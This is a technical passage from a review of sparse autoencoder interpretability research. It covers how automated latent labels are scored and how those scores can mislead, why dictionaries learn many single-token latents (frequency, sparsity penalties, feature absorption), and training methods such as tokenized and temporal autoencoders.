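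Fuzzing has a similar weakness. One label in EleutherAI's paper, for web links with query parameters, scores 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation, which requires a prediction for each token. The wrongly marked text in fuzzing is mostly not a link, so the scoring model only has to recognize links, whereas simulation requires it to predict which part of the link activates the latent.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some fuzzing tests can be passed without using the label. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for a GPT-2 Small dictionary, excerpts on which the latent fires have 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others have 3.6. A rule that is given the number of marks in non-firing excerpts and only counts marks gets a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on firing and non-firing excerpts) of 0.969. The language models that read the labels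 got 0.838.

When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while the score from a Llama model barely changed. This suggests that the Llama model wasn't just counting marks. In a separate simulation test on ordinary text, another scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled, so labels contain information about where latents fire. But a high fuzzing score is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

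### A "wait" latent with the label "backtracking"

A wrong label can still do well on random text. Suppose a latent fires on every "wait", and researchers collect its excerpts from solutions to mathematics problems. The labeller writes "backtracking" because "wait" usually introduces a correction in those solutions.

The detection test has 50 of these excerpts and 50 random ones. The scoring model finds backtracking in 45 of the first group. It also finds it in two of the random excerpts, where the latent is silent. The label is therefore right 45 + 48 = 93 times out of 100. The researchers then add two sets of 20 sentences in which the word and the concept come apart:

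| Test text | Latent | "Backtracking" is right | "The word wait" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 excerpts from solutions | fires | 45 | 50 |
| 50 random excerpts | silent | 48 | 50 |
| 20 sentences like "Please wait by the entrance" | fires | 0 | 20 |
| 20 sentences like "That led nowhere, so I'll start again" | silent | 0 | 20 |

The label fails on all 40 added sentences, and its total drops to 93 correct out of 140, or 66%. The label "the word wait" is right every time.

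Even on the original 100 excerpts, the correct label would have scored seven points higher. This normally goes unnoticed because the standard procedure scores only one label per latent, and 93% looks like a success. Writing a second label that names only the most common word and scoring both would take little extra work. If they score about the same, the test hasn't distinguished between them.

The two added sets also need different remedies. "Please wait by the entrance" makes the latent fire, so it can't appear in any sample of non-firing text, and researchers would have to collect firing excerpts from more varied sources to include sentences like it. The sentences about starting again are non-firing text, but random sampling would rarely find them.

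### Tests with harder text

Harder non-firing text can be found where a similar latent fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such text alongside the usual random test, with up to 50 excerpts per latent on which that latent does not fire but another with a similar decoder vector does. For example, one latent might respond to "the" in mathematics and a similar latent to "the" in physics. A label that mentions only the word would then fail. EleutherAI's paper proposed this kind of test and cited earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not distinguish similar latents.

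In Anthropic's contrastive test, Claude writes two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a given concept. The test uses latents that fire on only one of the sentences. Claude reads excerpts that activate one of these latents and predicts which sentence also activates it. Anthropic designed the test after finding cases such as a "flower" latent that fires on a description of one flower but not another. In such cases, either the latent doesn't capture the concept precisely or the interpretation is too loose.

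The close match in wording helps separate concepts from words, but it also means the test leaves out any latent for a word that appears in both sentences, because that latent fires on both. Claude works from excerpts instead of a label, so a good result shows that the latent is predictable, which is also true of many word detectors.

A third approach is to write new text from the label and check whether the latent fires. Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about third-person singular verbs, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) found that text written from this label did not activate it, a mismatch that random text might not have exposed. The latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and two new texts written from that description activated it more strongly than any excerpt on Neuronpedia.

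This works well when the label is much broader than the word, because someone writing examples of verbs will rarely choose "hates". It works less well when one word is common in examples of the concept. Someone writing examples of backtracking will often use "wait", so the latent would fire and the wrong label would pass. To prevent this, the instructions could forbid the latent's most common tokens.

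A latent with a high label score can also fail to fire reliably. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts that imitated a latent's excerpts instead of its label. They found eight latents with label scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the new texts. For three of these, they suspect an artefact, since the texts opened with the words that should activate the latent. They also found latents that fired reliably and looked interpretable but had label scores of 0.6 or less.

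### Labels for models with random weights

If a high label score showed that a dictionary had found learned concepts, a model that has learned nothing should produce low scores. Three groups have run controls to test this, and the first two randomized the language model.

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the same numbers but destroys what the model learned. A dictionary trained on the shuffled model had many single-token latents, such as ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code, and the team couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

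Their control also shows that a single-token latent is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. Even in a model with random weights, a token has the same embedding each time it occurs, and this can be enough for a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for it.

Heap and colleagues ran the comparison on Pythia models of several sizes, and measured label scores. They trained dictionaries on five versions of each model:

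- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random values of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives a token a new random embedding every time it occurs.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 latents drawn at random from each dictionary. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that label scores differed between trained and random weights in a one-layer model.

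The noise control helps to explain the result. Trained weights didn't produce good labels when tokens had no fixed embedding, and random weights did produce them when tokens had one. A stable vector for each token is therefore enough for high label scores, at least in larger models. (The noise also ruins everything the trained model would normally compute, so this control doesn't show that the scores depend on token identity alone.)

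The labels themselves show how a word becomes a concept. These latents all come from Pythia-6.9B with random weights:

| Weights | Token in the strongest excerpts | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| before training | "trainers" | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
| before training | "papers" | the word "papers" |
| all random | "Stark" | people or entities with possession or authority |
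| random, trained embeddings | "small" | adjectives of size, or things described by their size |
| random, trained embeddings | "tasks" | tasks, responsibilities or jobs |

The "trainers" latent is the clearest case. Its three strongest excerpts are about staff at a tennis club, training equipment and Asics running shoes. They share only the word "trainers", yet the label begins by describing people who train others. The "Stark" excerpts mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. An untrained model can't have learned a concept of coaching or authority, so these meanings came from the labeller. The label for "papers" does correctly name the word.

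Heap and colleagues also plotted each latent's score against its token entropy. In the randomized models, the labels fit worse as entropy rose. The noise control had high entropy and low scores. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fire on many different tokens and still match a label. Such a latent could still detect a long list of words, but it isn't a single-token latent with an impressive label. The average score doesn't show this difference between trained and random models.

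### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the dictionary but left the language model unchanged. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and tested labels for 200 latents from each dictionary. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the strongest excerpts, and a second copy of GPT-4o-mini tested the label on 50 excerpts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't.

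An ordinary BatchTopK dictionary had an average label score of 0.90, and one whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has learned meaningful latents.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because this dictionary was far from random. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a unit vector at that limit still has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. Training can turn this component to any perpendicular direction. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, was also free to change during training.

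A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its latents still had label scores above 0.7. Guessing would almost never score that high on 100 test excerpts. Similar texts already have similar activations in the model, so a random direction with a high threshold can pick out a group of related words by chance. One label from these constrained dictionaries is "terms related to measurements and quantities", which sounds like a concept the dictionary had to discover.

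A label can describe where a latent fires fairly well even when training did not affect the latent's direction. A label that predicts the activations is therefore not enough to show that the dictionary has found a concept the model uses, though trained dictionaries may still contain such concepts.

### How often labels report the word

Labels do often name the word. Cho and colleagues checked whether the Neuronpedia label for a GPT-2 Small latent contains the token that activates it most. It did for 64% of their single-token latents and for 8% of the others. The share depends on how strictly they define a single-token latent:

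| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete word required | Latents | Label contains the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 81% |

When one word dominates the excerpts, the label usually includes it, and does so more often as the dominance grows. This is good evidence that labellers don't always turn words into concepts.

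But a label can contain the word and still describe a concept. "The concept of a buffer" would count as a match because it contains "buffer", and so would Heap and colleagues' label about tasks, responsibilities or jobs, because it contains "tasks". The measure can also miss a correct label that uses a different form of the word, since it requires the exact token apart from capitalization. The 64% could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many labels identify a word detector.

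The sample is also favourable. Most of the 364 latents in the third row come from the first dictionary, before attention adds any context, so their excerpts have little in common except the word. In later layers, a latent may respond to a word mainly in one kind of text, and its excerpts then share a subject as well. A labeller is most likely to name the subject in these cases, and the 64% is weak evidence about them.

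The labelling method probably matters too. For years, Neuronpedia's main method listed the tokens of the five strongest excerpts with their activations, which draws attention to single words. EleutherAI's method shows whole passages and discourages lists of tokens. One could compare them directly by running both on the same single-token latents and counting how often each labels a latent as responding to a word.

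### Labels for what a latent promotes

Some latents are hard to label from the text they fire on because the shared pattern is in the text that follows. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a Neuronpedia method for labelling them. The labeller gets the tokens that activate the latent most, the tokens immediately after those, and the tokens whose scores the latent raises most according to the logit lens. If the tokens that come immediately after share a pattern, the label takes the form "say X".

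Lin's examples come from transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce what an MLP computes from its input. The older method labelled one latent "citation numbers". The token after its strongest activation is always "8", and the new label is "say 8". For another latent, the older label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens it promotes most are all city names, and the new label is "cities".

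The promoted tokens show what the latent does to the output in the second case but not in the first. Lin notes that the tokens promoted by the "say 8" latent have nothing to do with the number 8. Its label therefore rests only on the text that comes after the latent fires in the excerpts. Later layers might turn the latent's signal into a prediction of "8", but the excerpts can't show this. Removing the latent would be a better test. If the score for "8" doesn't fall, "fires before 8" would be a more accurate label than "say 8".

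EleutherAI's paper proposes a score for labels of this kind. It amplifies the latent while the model writes, and measures how much more likely the label $z$ seems to a scoring model after reading the result:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the latent amplified})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

A latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Across the latents tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A poor label score can therefore mean that the labeller tried to describe the text that activates the latent when it should have described the latent's effect on the output.

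Promoted tokens can also provide an independent check on an ordinary label, because the sparse autoencoder's training doesn't use them. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude labels based on the text where each latent fires, then asked it to judge whether the latent promotes a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for single neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels therefore capture something about how the model uses the latents. But this check doesn't distinguish word latents from concept latents, because a latent for the word "theorem" and a latent for mathematics as a topic could both promote mathematical terms.

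### Formats that force a choice

A label written as an ordinary sentence can leave it unclear whether a latent responds to a word or to its meaning. "References to colour" might describe a latent for "color" (a symbol), one for "color" and "colors" (a lexeme), or one for "red" and "blue" (a field). The format of Boggust and colleagues, used earlier to measure complexity, requires the labeller to choose one of these three types and to add a context if the latent needs one.

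Boggust and colleagues found that these structured labels were about as accurate as prose labels on 100 latents per layer from three sets of dictionaries. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. Given different excerpts for the same latent, the prose methods produced the identical label 12.2% and 0% of the time, while the structured method did so about a third of the time.

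They also tested whether the labels help people. Twenty-four AI experts read labels for 12 latents, and for each latent wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that shouldn't. The structured labels did at least as well as prose labels on nine of the 12. One latent fires on "expected to", and its prose label added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore wrote a sentence about the meaning of the phrase "expected to" as the example that shouldn't activate the latent, but the sentence activated it strongly. The structured label gave only the words, and participants who read it didn't make this mistake.

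Short labels sometimes left out information that people needed. The structured label "days of the week" led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The prose label mentioned specific events, and people who read it wrote longer phrases that activated the latent more strongly.

A forced choice also gives the labeller no evidence about which option is right. In the invented case, the labeller would have to choose between the symbol "wait" and the field "backtracking" from excerpts in which the two nearly always occur together. But because the choice is explicit, researchers know which sentences to write to test it.

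## Why dictionary training produces so many token latents

More than a third of the latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries that Dooms and Wilhelm studied seem to be token latents. Training optimizes only for low reconstruction error and a low sparsity penalty, so token latents must help lower one or both.

### Common words and the average error

The reconstruction error is an average over all positions in the training text. How much a latent lowers it depends on how often the latent is useful and how much error it removes each time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as a problem of allocating latents on this basis. Suppose the model represents many separate things, and thing $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$. If $n_i$ latents serve it, the remaining error on it is $L_i(n_i)$. A dictionary of width $N$ then has the lowest error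 when the numbers $n_i$ minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This shows why frequency matters, although it leaves out absorption and any overlap between directions. If a word makes up one token in 1,000 and a latent removes 30 units of error each time the word occurs, the latent lowers the average error by 0.03 units per token. A latent for a particular twenty-word sequence that occurs once in ten million tokens would have to remove 300,000 units each time to lower the average by the same amount.

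Real text is at least this uneven. Dooms and Wilhelm found that many short sequences in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same kind. The start of each training text adds to the imbalance. At the first token after the start-of-text marker, GPT-2 can produce at most 50,257 different vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, so the vectors for common tokens recur exactly. At the second token, the maximum is about 2.5 billion.

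If this imbalance shapes the dictionary, the dictionary should reconstruct common tokens better than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this at layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. More frequent tokens had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents. The error also fell with frequency for pairs of tokens, though less clearly. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest this is because common pairs, such as " of the", consist of common tokens.

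The result is a correlation, and the vectors of common tokens might be easier to reconstruct for another reason, such as being shorter. Training the same kind of dictionary on text in which these words are equally common would show how much of the difference comes from frequency.

Frequency also can't explain everything, because some topics are common. In the invented text of a million tokens used earlier, the latent for mathematics as a topic fires 20,000 times, while "the" in mathematics occurs only 2,000 times. The imbalance makes training less likely to learn latents for long, exact sequences, but not latents for common topics. For training to favor token latents over topic latents as well, the current token must account for a large part of each vector.

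### How close a vector stays to its token

Dooms and Wilhelm measured this in two ways. First, they cut each text down to its last few tokens and compared the vector at the final position with the one from the full text. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation at every layer. They also compared the final vectors of 38,000 texts with the vectors that single tokens produce on their own. The average cosine similarity to the best-matching token was very high in every model and layer they tested, and the text's own last token was often almost the best match.

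A high cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because all the vectors in a layer can share a large common component. The ranking of the matches is more convincing, since the closest match was the text's own last token or a variant of it in more than 20% of texts, which would almost never happen by chance.

This result is compatible with *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which seems to find the opposite, that most of a vector comes from context. The paper reports that a weighted sum of the vectors at 500 earlier positions can account for up to 80% of the variance of the vector at the current position. But a common word will usually have occurred among the previous 500 tokens, so the sum can include earlier vectors for the same word. Some of the 80% may therefore be token identity.

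### Which words get their own latent

Single-token latents tend to correspond to words of middling frequency, which seems to count against the frequency explanation. Cho and colleagues compared the latents' distribution over frequency ranks with three simple rules: every token is equally likely to have a latent, tokens have latents in proportion to their frequency, or single-token latents follow the same distribution as other latents. All three were clearly inconsistent with the data, and Cho and colleagues conclude that simple allocation models are ruled out.

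The picture changes when we allow for the number of tokens in each range. There are only 1,000 tokens in the top thousand, but 9,000 in the next range. Applying the published percentages to the 331 single-token latents in GPT-2's first dictionary gives these approximate counts:

| Frequency rank of the token | Tokens in the range | Single-token latents | Latents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
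| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 19 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 220 | 24 |
| above 10,000 | about 40,000 | 92 | 2 |

A token among the 10,000 most common is about ten times as likely to have its own latent as a rarer one. Within the top 10,000, frequency makes little difference. This is roughly what the allocation problem predicts for the first dictionary, where a token has the same embedding each time. One latent can reconstruct that embedding, so a second latent for "the" would remove little further error, however common "the" is. The rule that Cho and colleagues reject, latents in proportion to frequency, isn't what the frequency explanation requires. (The table covers only latents that meet their strict conditions, which miss many token latents.)

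### The sparsity penalty and scattered variation

The penalty on active latents may also favour words. Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a simplified model of reasoning text. They divide the activation vector into a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and everything else about the reasoning, which varies from one text to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The cue lies along $v_1$ with strength $a$. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over the other $k-1$ directions, with an average squared length of one. The average energy (squared length) of the varying part is therefore $b^2$, however many directions share it.

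Ma and colleagues then assume an ideal dictionary with exactly one latent for each direction. It could reconstruct $h$ perfectly if there were no penalty, so anything it loses is due to sparsity alone. The activations $z$ are the ones that minimize

$$\lVert h - \textstyle\sum_i z_i v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for each latent separately. Each activation equals the vector's component in that direction minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if the component is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue's latent therefore has activation $a - \lambda/2$ when $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, regardless of how many other directions there are.

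The varying part fares worse. Its typical component in any one direction is $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, which shrinks as the number of directions grows, while the threshold stays at $\lambda/2$. Let $u$ be the threshold divided by this typical component. The theorem limits the average energy that the latents recover from the varying part:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u} \qquad\text{where}\qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

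With $\lambda/b = 0.2$, the threshold is $0.1\,b$:

| Directions of variation | Typical component | $u$ | Limit on recovered energy | Exact average | Latents active on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.100\,b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% | 32 |
| 900 | $0.033\,b$ | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 2 |

The exact averages for the same model show that the limit is generous. If the cue is as strong as the varying part ($a = b$), its latent keeps 81% of the cue's energy in both rows. A dictionary can therefore keep the word almost intact while losing nearly everything else.

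The result depends on the variation being spread evenly over many directions. If backtracking took a few common forms, a trained dictionary could have a latent for each, and each could be strong enough to pass the threshold.

More importantly, the model contains only one stable direction, and Ma and colleagues assign it to the cue word. They assume that the varying part averages to zero, so reasoning texts have no direction in common apart from the cue's. If there were another, with strength $c$, its latent would have activation $c - \lambda/2$ and would survive just as the cue's latent does. The theorem shows that the penalty favours stable directions over scattered variation, but not that the stable directions are words.

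Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simplified and doesn't describe how training chooses its directions. They use it to motivate their experiments. They also prove a version for TopK, where the recovered share of the varying part is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

This limit is much weaker in practice. With 32 active latents, it is 60% for 900 directions and still 16% for 4,000, which is close to the dimension of the residual stream in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

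### When a token latent absorbs a general one

Sparsity can favour token latents even when the general concept has a stable direction. This happens when a specific feature always occurs with a more general one. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed what a sparse autoencoder does in such cases.

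Suppose the model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "short", and that both have strength 1 when it reads "short". A dictionary can represent this in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of the "short" latent | short | short + starts with S |
| Active on "sand" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Active on "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" |
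| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both reconstruct the two words perfectly, but absorption needs only one active latent for "short" instead of two. Chanin and colleagues also consider the cases in between. If the "short" latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the S direction, the general latent's activation on "short" falls to $1-\delta$. Let $p$ be the frequency of "short" and $q$ the frequency of other words that start with S. The average penalty from the two latents is then

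$$p\,(2-\delta) + q$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the general latent is completely silent on "short". This calculation lets the "short" latent's decoder vector grow longer. If training holds every decoder vector at length one, the latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to reconstruct both directions. That is still less than 2, so absorption still lowers the loss.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general result from the L1 loss. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is also active. Separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" break this rule, because "short" starts with S and so its latent would be active only when the other is. The result applies to an idealized dictionary in which the encoder places no limits on the activations.

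Absorption also occurs in real dictionaries. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1085, a token latent for "short" and its variants, fires there instead. To find the model's direction for the letter S, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. Latent 1085's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 does on those words.

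The model uses this information. When Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short", deleting latent 1085 harmed the answer far more than deleting any other latent. After they removed the S direction from the latent's decoder vector, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect.

### How widespread absorption is

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues took the following steps for each letter:

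1. They trained a probe for the letter and found the latents that best detect it.
2. They collected the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each of these words, they estimated how much deleting each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the other letters.
4. They counted the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

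The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in L1, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed information and cases where the general latent still fires weakly. In simulated data, weak firing occurred when the strength of the general direction varied a little. The general latent then fired at about 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs that also contained the specific direction, and didn't fire at all if the general direction was unusually weak. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by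 then attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

### Gaps in a concept latent

Absorption makes token latents more useful to the dictionary, because a general latent that would otherwise be active can stay off when a token latent's word occurs. It also makes general latents less reliable. The excerpts that activate latent 6510 most strongly all contain words that start with S, so the obvious label is "starts with S", but neither the excerpts nor the label reveals that the latent doesn't activate on "short".

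Predicting such gaps requires knowing which other words have their own latents, and this changes from one dictionary to another. Chanin and colleagues found that the letters most affected varied widely between dictionaries. They warn that this is a problem for using a latent to detect bias or deception, because there may be no list of the cases on which it should fire. They chose spelling because it has such a list. The same calculation applies to latents for fish and "trout", but they measured only first letters.

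Some gaps occur because the dictionary has lost information, not because of absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also finds that absorption increases with width and sparsity. However, in ReLU dictionaries with fewer than about 50 active latents, the main latents for a letter fire on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent represents the letter for the words they miss.

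*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that when a prompt is made more specific, for example by adding an adjective, some latents that were active on the original prompt become inactive. Absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one, is unlikely to be the main cause, because the pattern is much the same in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption.

### The model or the method

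Researchers disagree about what the large number of token latents implies about language models. Some think token information dominates the activations and the dictionary accurately reflects this. Others think the activations contain richer structure that the training objective fails to capture. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) consider a fault in the method more plausible than a strong form of the first view, in which language models lack deep semantic structure and only predict the next token well.

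The two views make different predictions:

| Test | If token information dominates | If the objective misses richer structure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a probe on the activations with the best latent for the same property | the probe does little better | the probe does clearly better |
| Train on the same activations with a different objective | concept latents stay rare, or reconstruction gets much worse | concept latents become more common at little cost |
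| Follow a latent's direction after the latent has fired | the signal disappears when the next token comes | the signal often continues |

Chanin and colleagues' results are relevant to the first test. The best latents for first letters did not perform as well as the probes in any of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so a dictionary doesn't represent even token information faithfully. The comparison is not fully fair, because only the probes were trained on labelled examples. It also covers only a word's first letter, which is hardly deep semantic structure.

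In the second, more direct test, Bhalla and colleagues changed the training objective so that some latents had to stay similar from one token to the next. Classifiers identified the subject of an exam question significantly better from these dictionaries' latents than from those of ordinary dictionaries, and reconstruction remained competitive. Both kinds of dictionary compute their latents from the same activations, so those activations already contained the information about the subject.

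On the third test, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a latent's direction persists after the latent fires. Adding a contribution from the latents' activations a few tokens earlier also improved the reconstruction of the current vector. Shuffled activations gave no improvement, so the gain depends on the actual preceding text.

Lubana and colleagues explain why ordinary training doesn't make use of this continuity. The loss is a sum over positions, and each term depends on only one position, so shuffling all the positions in the training data would leave the loss unchanged. This amounts to assuming that the latents active at one position are statistically independent of those active at the next, which is a poor assumption for text that stays on one subject.

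A topic latent that fires at 200 positions in a passage adds to the penalty 200 times, but it can also lower the error 200 times, so firing often doesn't put it at a disadvantage compared with token latents. The loss doesn't reward it further for staying active. Ordinary dictionaries do contain topic latents, including the one for base64.

The number of active latents may matter more. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations vary in at each position and found that this number rises steadily through a text. The model has more to represent later in the text, but the sparsity penalty is the same at every position. They show that when too few latents are active to cover all this variation, even very similar activations can get different sets of latents.

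There is also good evidence that token information makes up a large part of the activations. For example, deep-layer vectors are close to the vectors of their tokens, and Ait Hou and Hwa's results on attention outputs support the same conclusion. The token latents themselves are weaker evidence, because they also appear in dictionaries trained on models with random weights.

These findings are consistent if token information is a large part of what the vectors contain, but far from all of it. The loss measures error by squared length. A direction for the subject of a text might account for only 2% of a vector's squared length, yet a classifier could still read it easily and the model might rely on it heavily. But a latent for that direction can reduce the error by at most 2% of the vector's squared length, so training will often learn a latent for a common word instead. The first view therefore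 explains well why training produces token latents, but its strong form, that there is little else to find, conflicts with the results from Bhalla and colleagues.

Dorrell's argument limits what we can infer about a model from the structure of its dictionary. Feature splitting and absorption both follow from the training objective when one concept includes another. For example, the model may still have a general direction for base64 even if a wider dictionary splits the single base64 latent into separate latents for letters and digits.

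## Training methods that change the mix

Researchers can test whether token latents come from the training objective or from the model's activations by changing the objective and seeing which latents result. Several groups have done this since 2025, usually because they wanted more useful dictionaries. Anthropic, for example, uses latents to look for worrying behaviour in transcripts, and calls many of them "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

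| Method | Input | What the dictionary must reconstruct | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | vector at one token | the same vector | nothing |
| Tokenized | vector at one token | the same vector | a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary |
| Temporal | vector at one token | the same vector | a reward when some latents stay similar from token to token |
| Persistent | vector at one token | the same vector | latents keep part of their earlier activation |
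| Mean-Chunk | average over a passage | the same average | nothing |
| Cross-Chunk | average over a passage | the average of the next or previous passage | nothing |
| Turn-averaged | average over one turn of a conversation | the same average | nothing |

### A stored vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm give the dictionary the token's part of each vector for free. Their tokenized autoencoder has a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the decoder adds the entry for the current token $t$:

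$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + v_t$$

Each $v_t$ starts as the vector the model produces for that token on its own, and training then adjusts it. The encoder stays the same. The latents now have to supply only what the table leaves out, which is mostly the effect of context.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized dictionaries matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. So roughly a quarter of the active latents in ordinary dictionaries may have been used to reconstruct the token.

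The table still works like 50,257 extra token latents, exactly one of which is active at each position, but the count of active latents excludes them. The table also holds about twice as many numbers as the encoder and decoder of these 12,288-latent dictionaries combined.

The method also helped in Pythia-1.4B, but less in deeper layers. Replacing the model's activations with a reconstruction makes its predictions worse, and the table reduced this effect by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. The benefit may shrink because the token's share of the vector shrinks with depth. However, Dooms and Wilhelm trained these dictionaries on only 70 million tokens, so the trend may partly reflect unfinished training.

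Fewer than 5% of the latents in the tokenized GPT-2 dictionaries fire on any token by itself, compared with 76% in Bloom's dictionary for the same layer. Much of this difference follows from the design. The table starts with exactly the vector that each token produces on its own, so the latents have almost nothing to add for single tokens. So few token-identity latents remain, but the rest could be token-in-context latents or concept latents.

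Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of five dictionaries for complexity and consistency, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. Complexity runs from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), and consistency from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| Dictionary | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's ordinary dictionary | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| ReLU | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| ReLU with a token table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
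| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with a token table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The token table raised the complexity ratings of both types of dictionary. But Bloom's dictionary, which has no token table, scored only half a point below the best tokenized one. The three ordinary dictionaries' scores differ by more than that, so other details of training matter too. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the ratings as preliminary because the samples are small.

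The method's drawback is that the latents no longer account for the whole vector. The table adds the same vector for "told" every time the word occurs, so it can't show whether the model represents the word more strongly in some places than in others. Sparsity figures are also hard to compare with those of ordinary dictionaries, which have to use latents to represent the token.

This experiment supports both sides of the debate over what causes token latents. It shows that they arise because the dictionary has to reconstruct the token, but also that the token makes up a large part of what it has to reconstruct.

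### Rewarding latents that stay similar

Bhalla and colleagues start from the observation that the subject of a text usually stays the same from one word to the next, while grammar and word choice change. Their temporal autoencoder sets aside 20% of its latents as a high-level group. Training pushes this group to reconstruct each vector by itself, and the whole dictionary to reconstruct it more fully. A third term in the loss compares the group's activations at one token, $z_t$, with its activations at the token before. For text $i$ in a batch of $N$ texts, the main part of this term is

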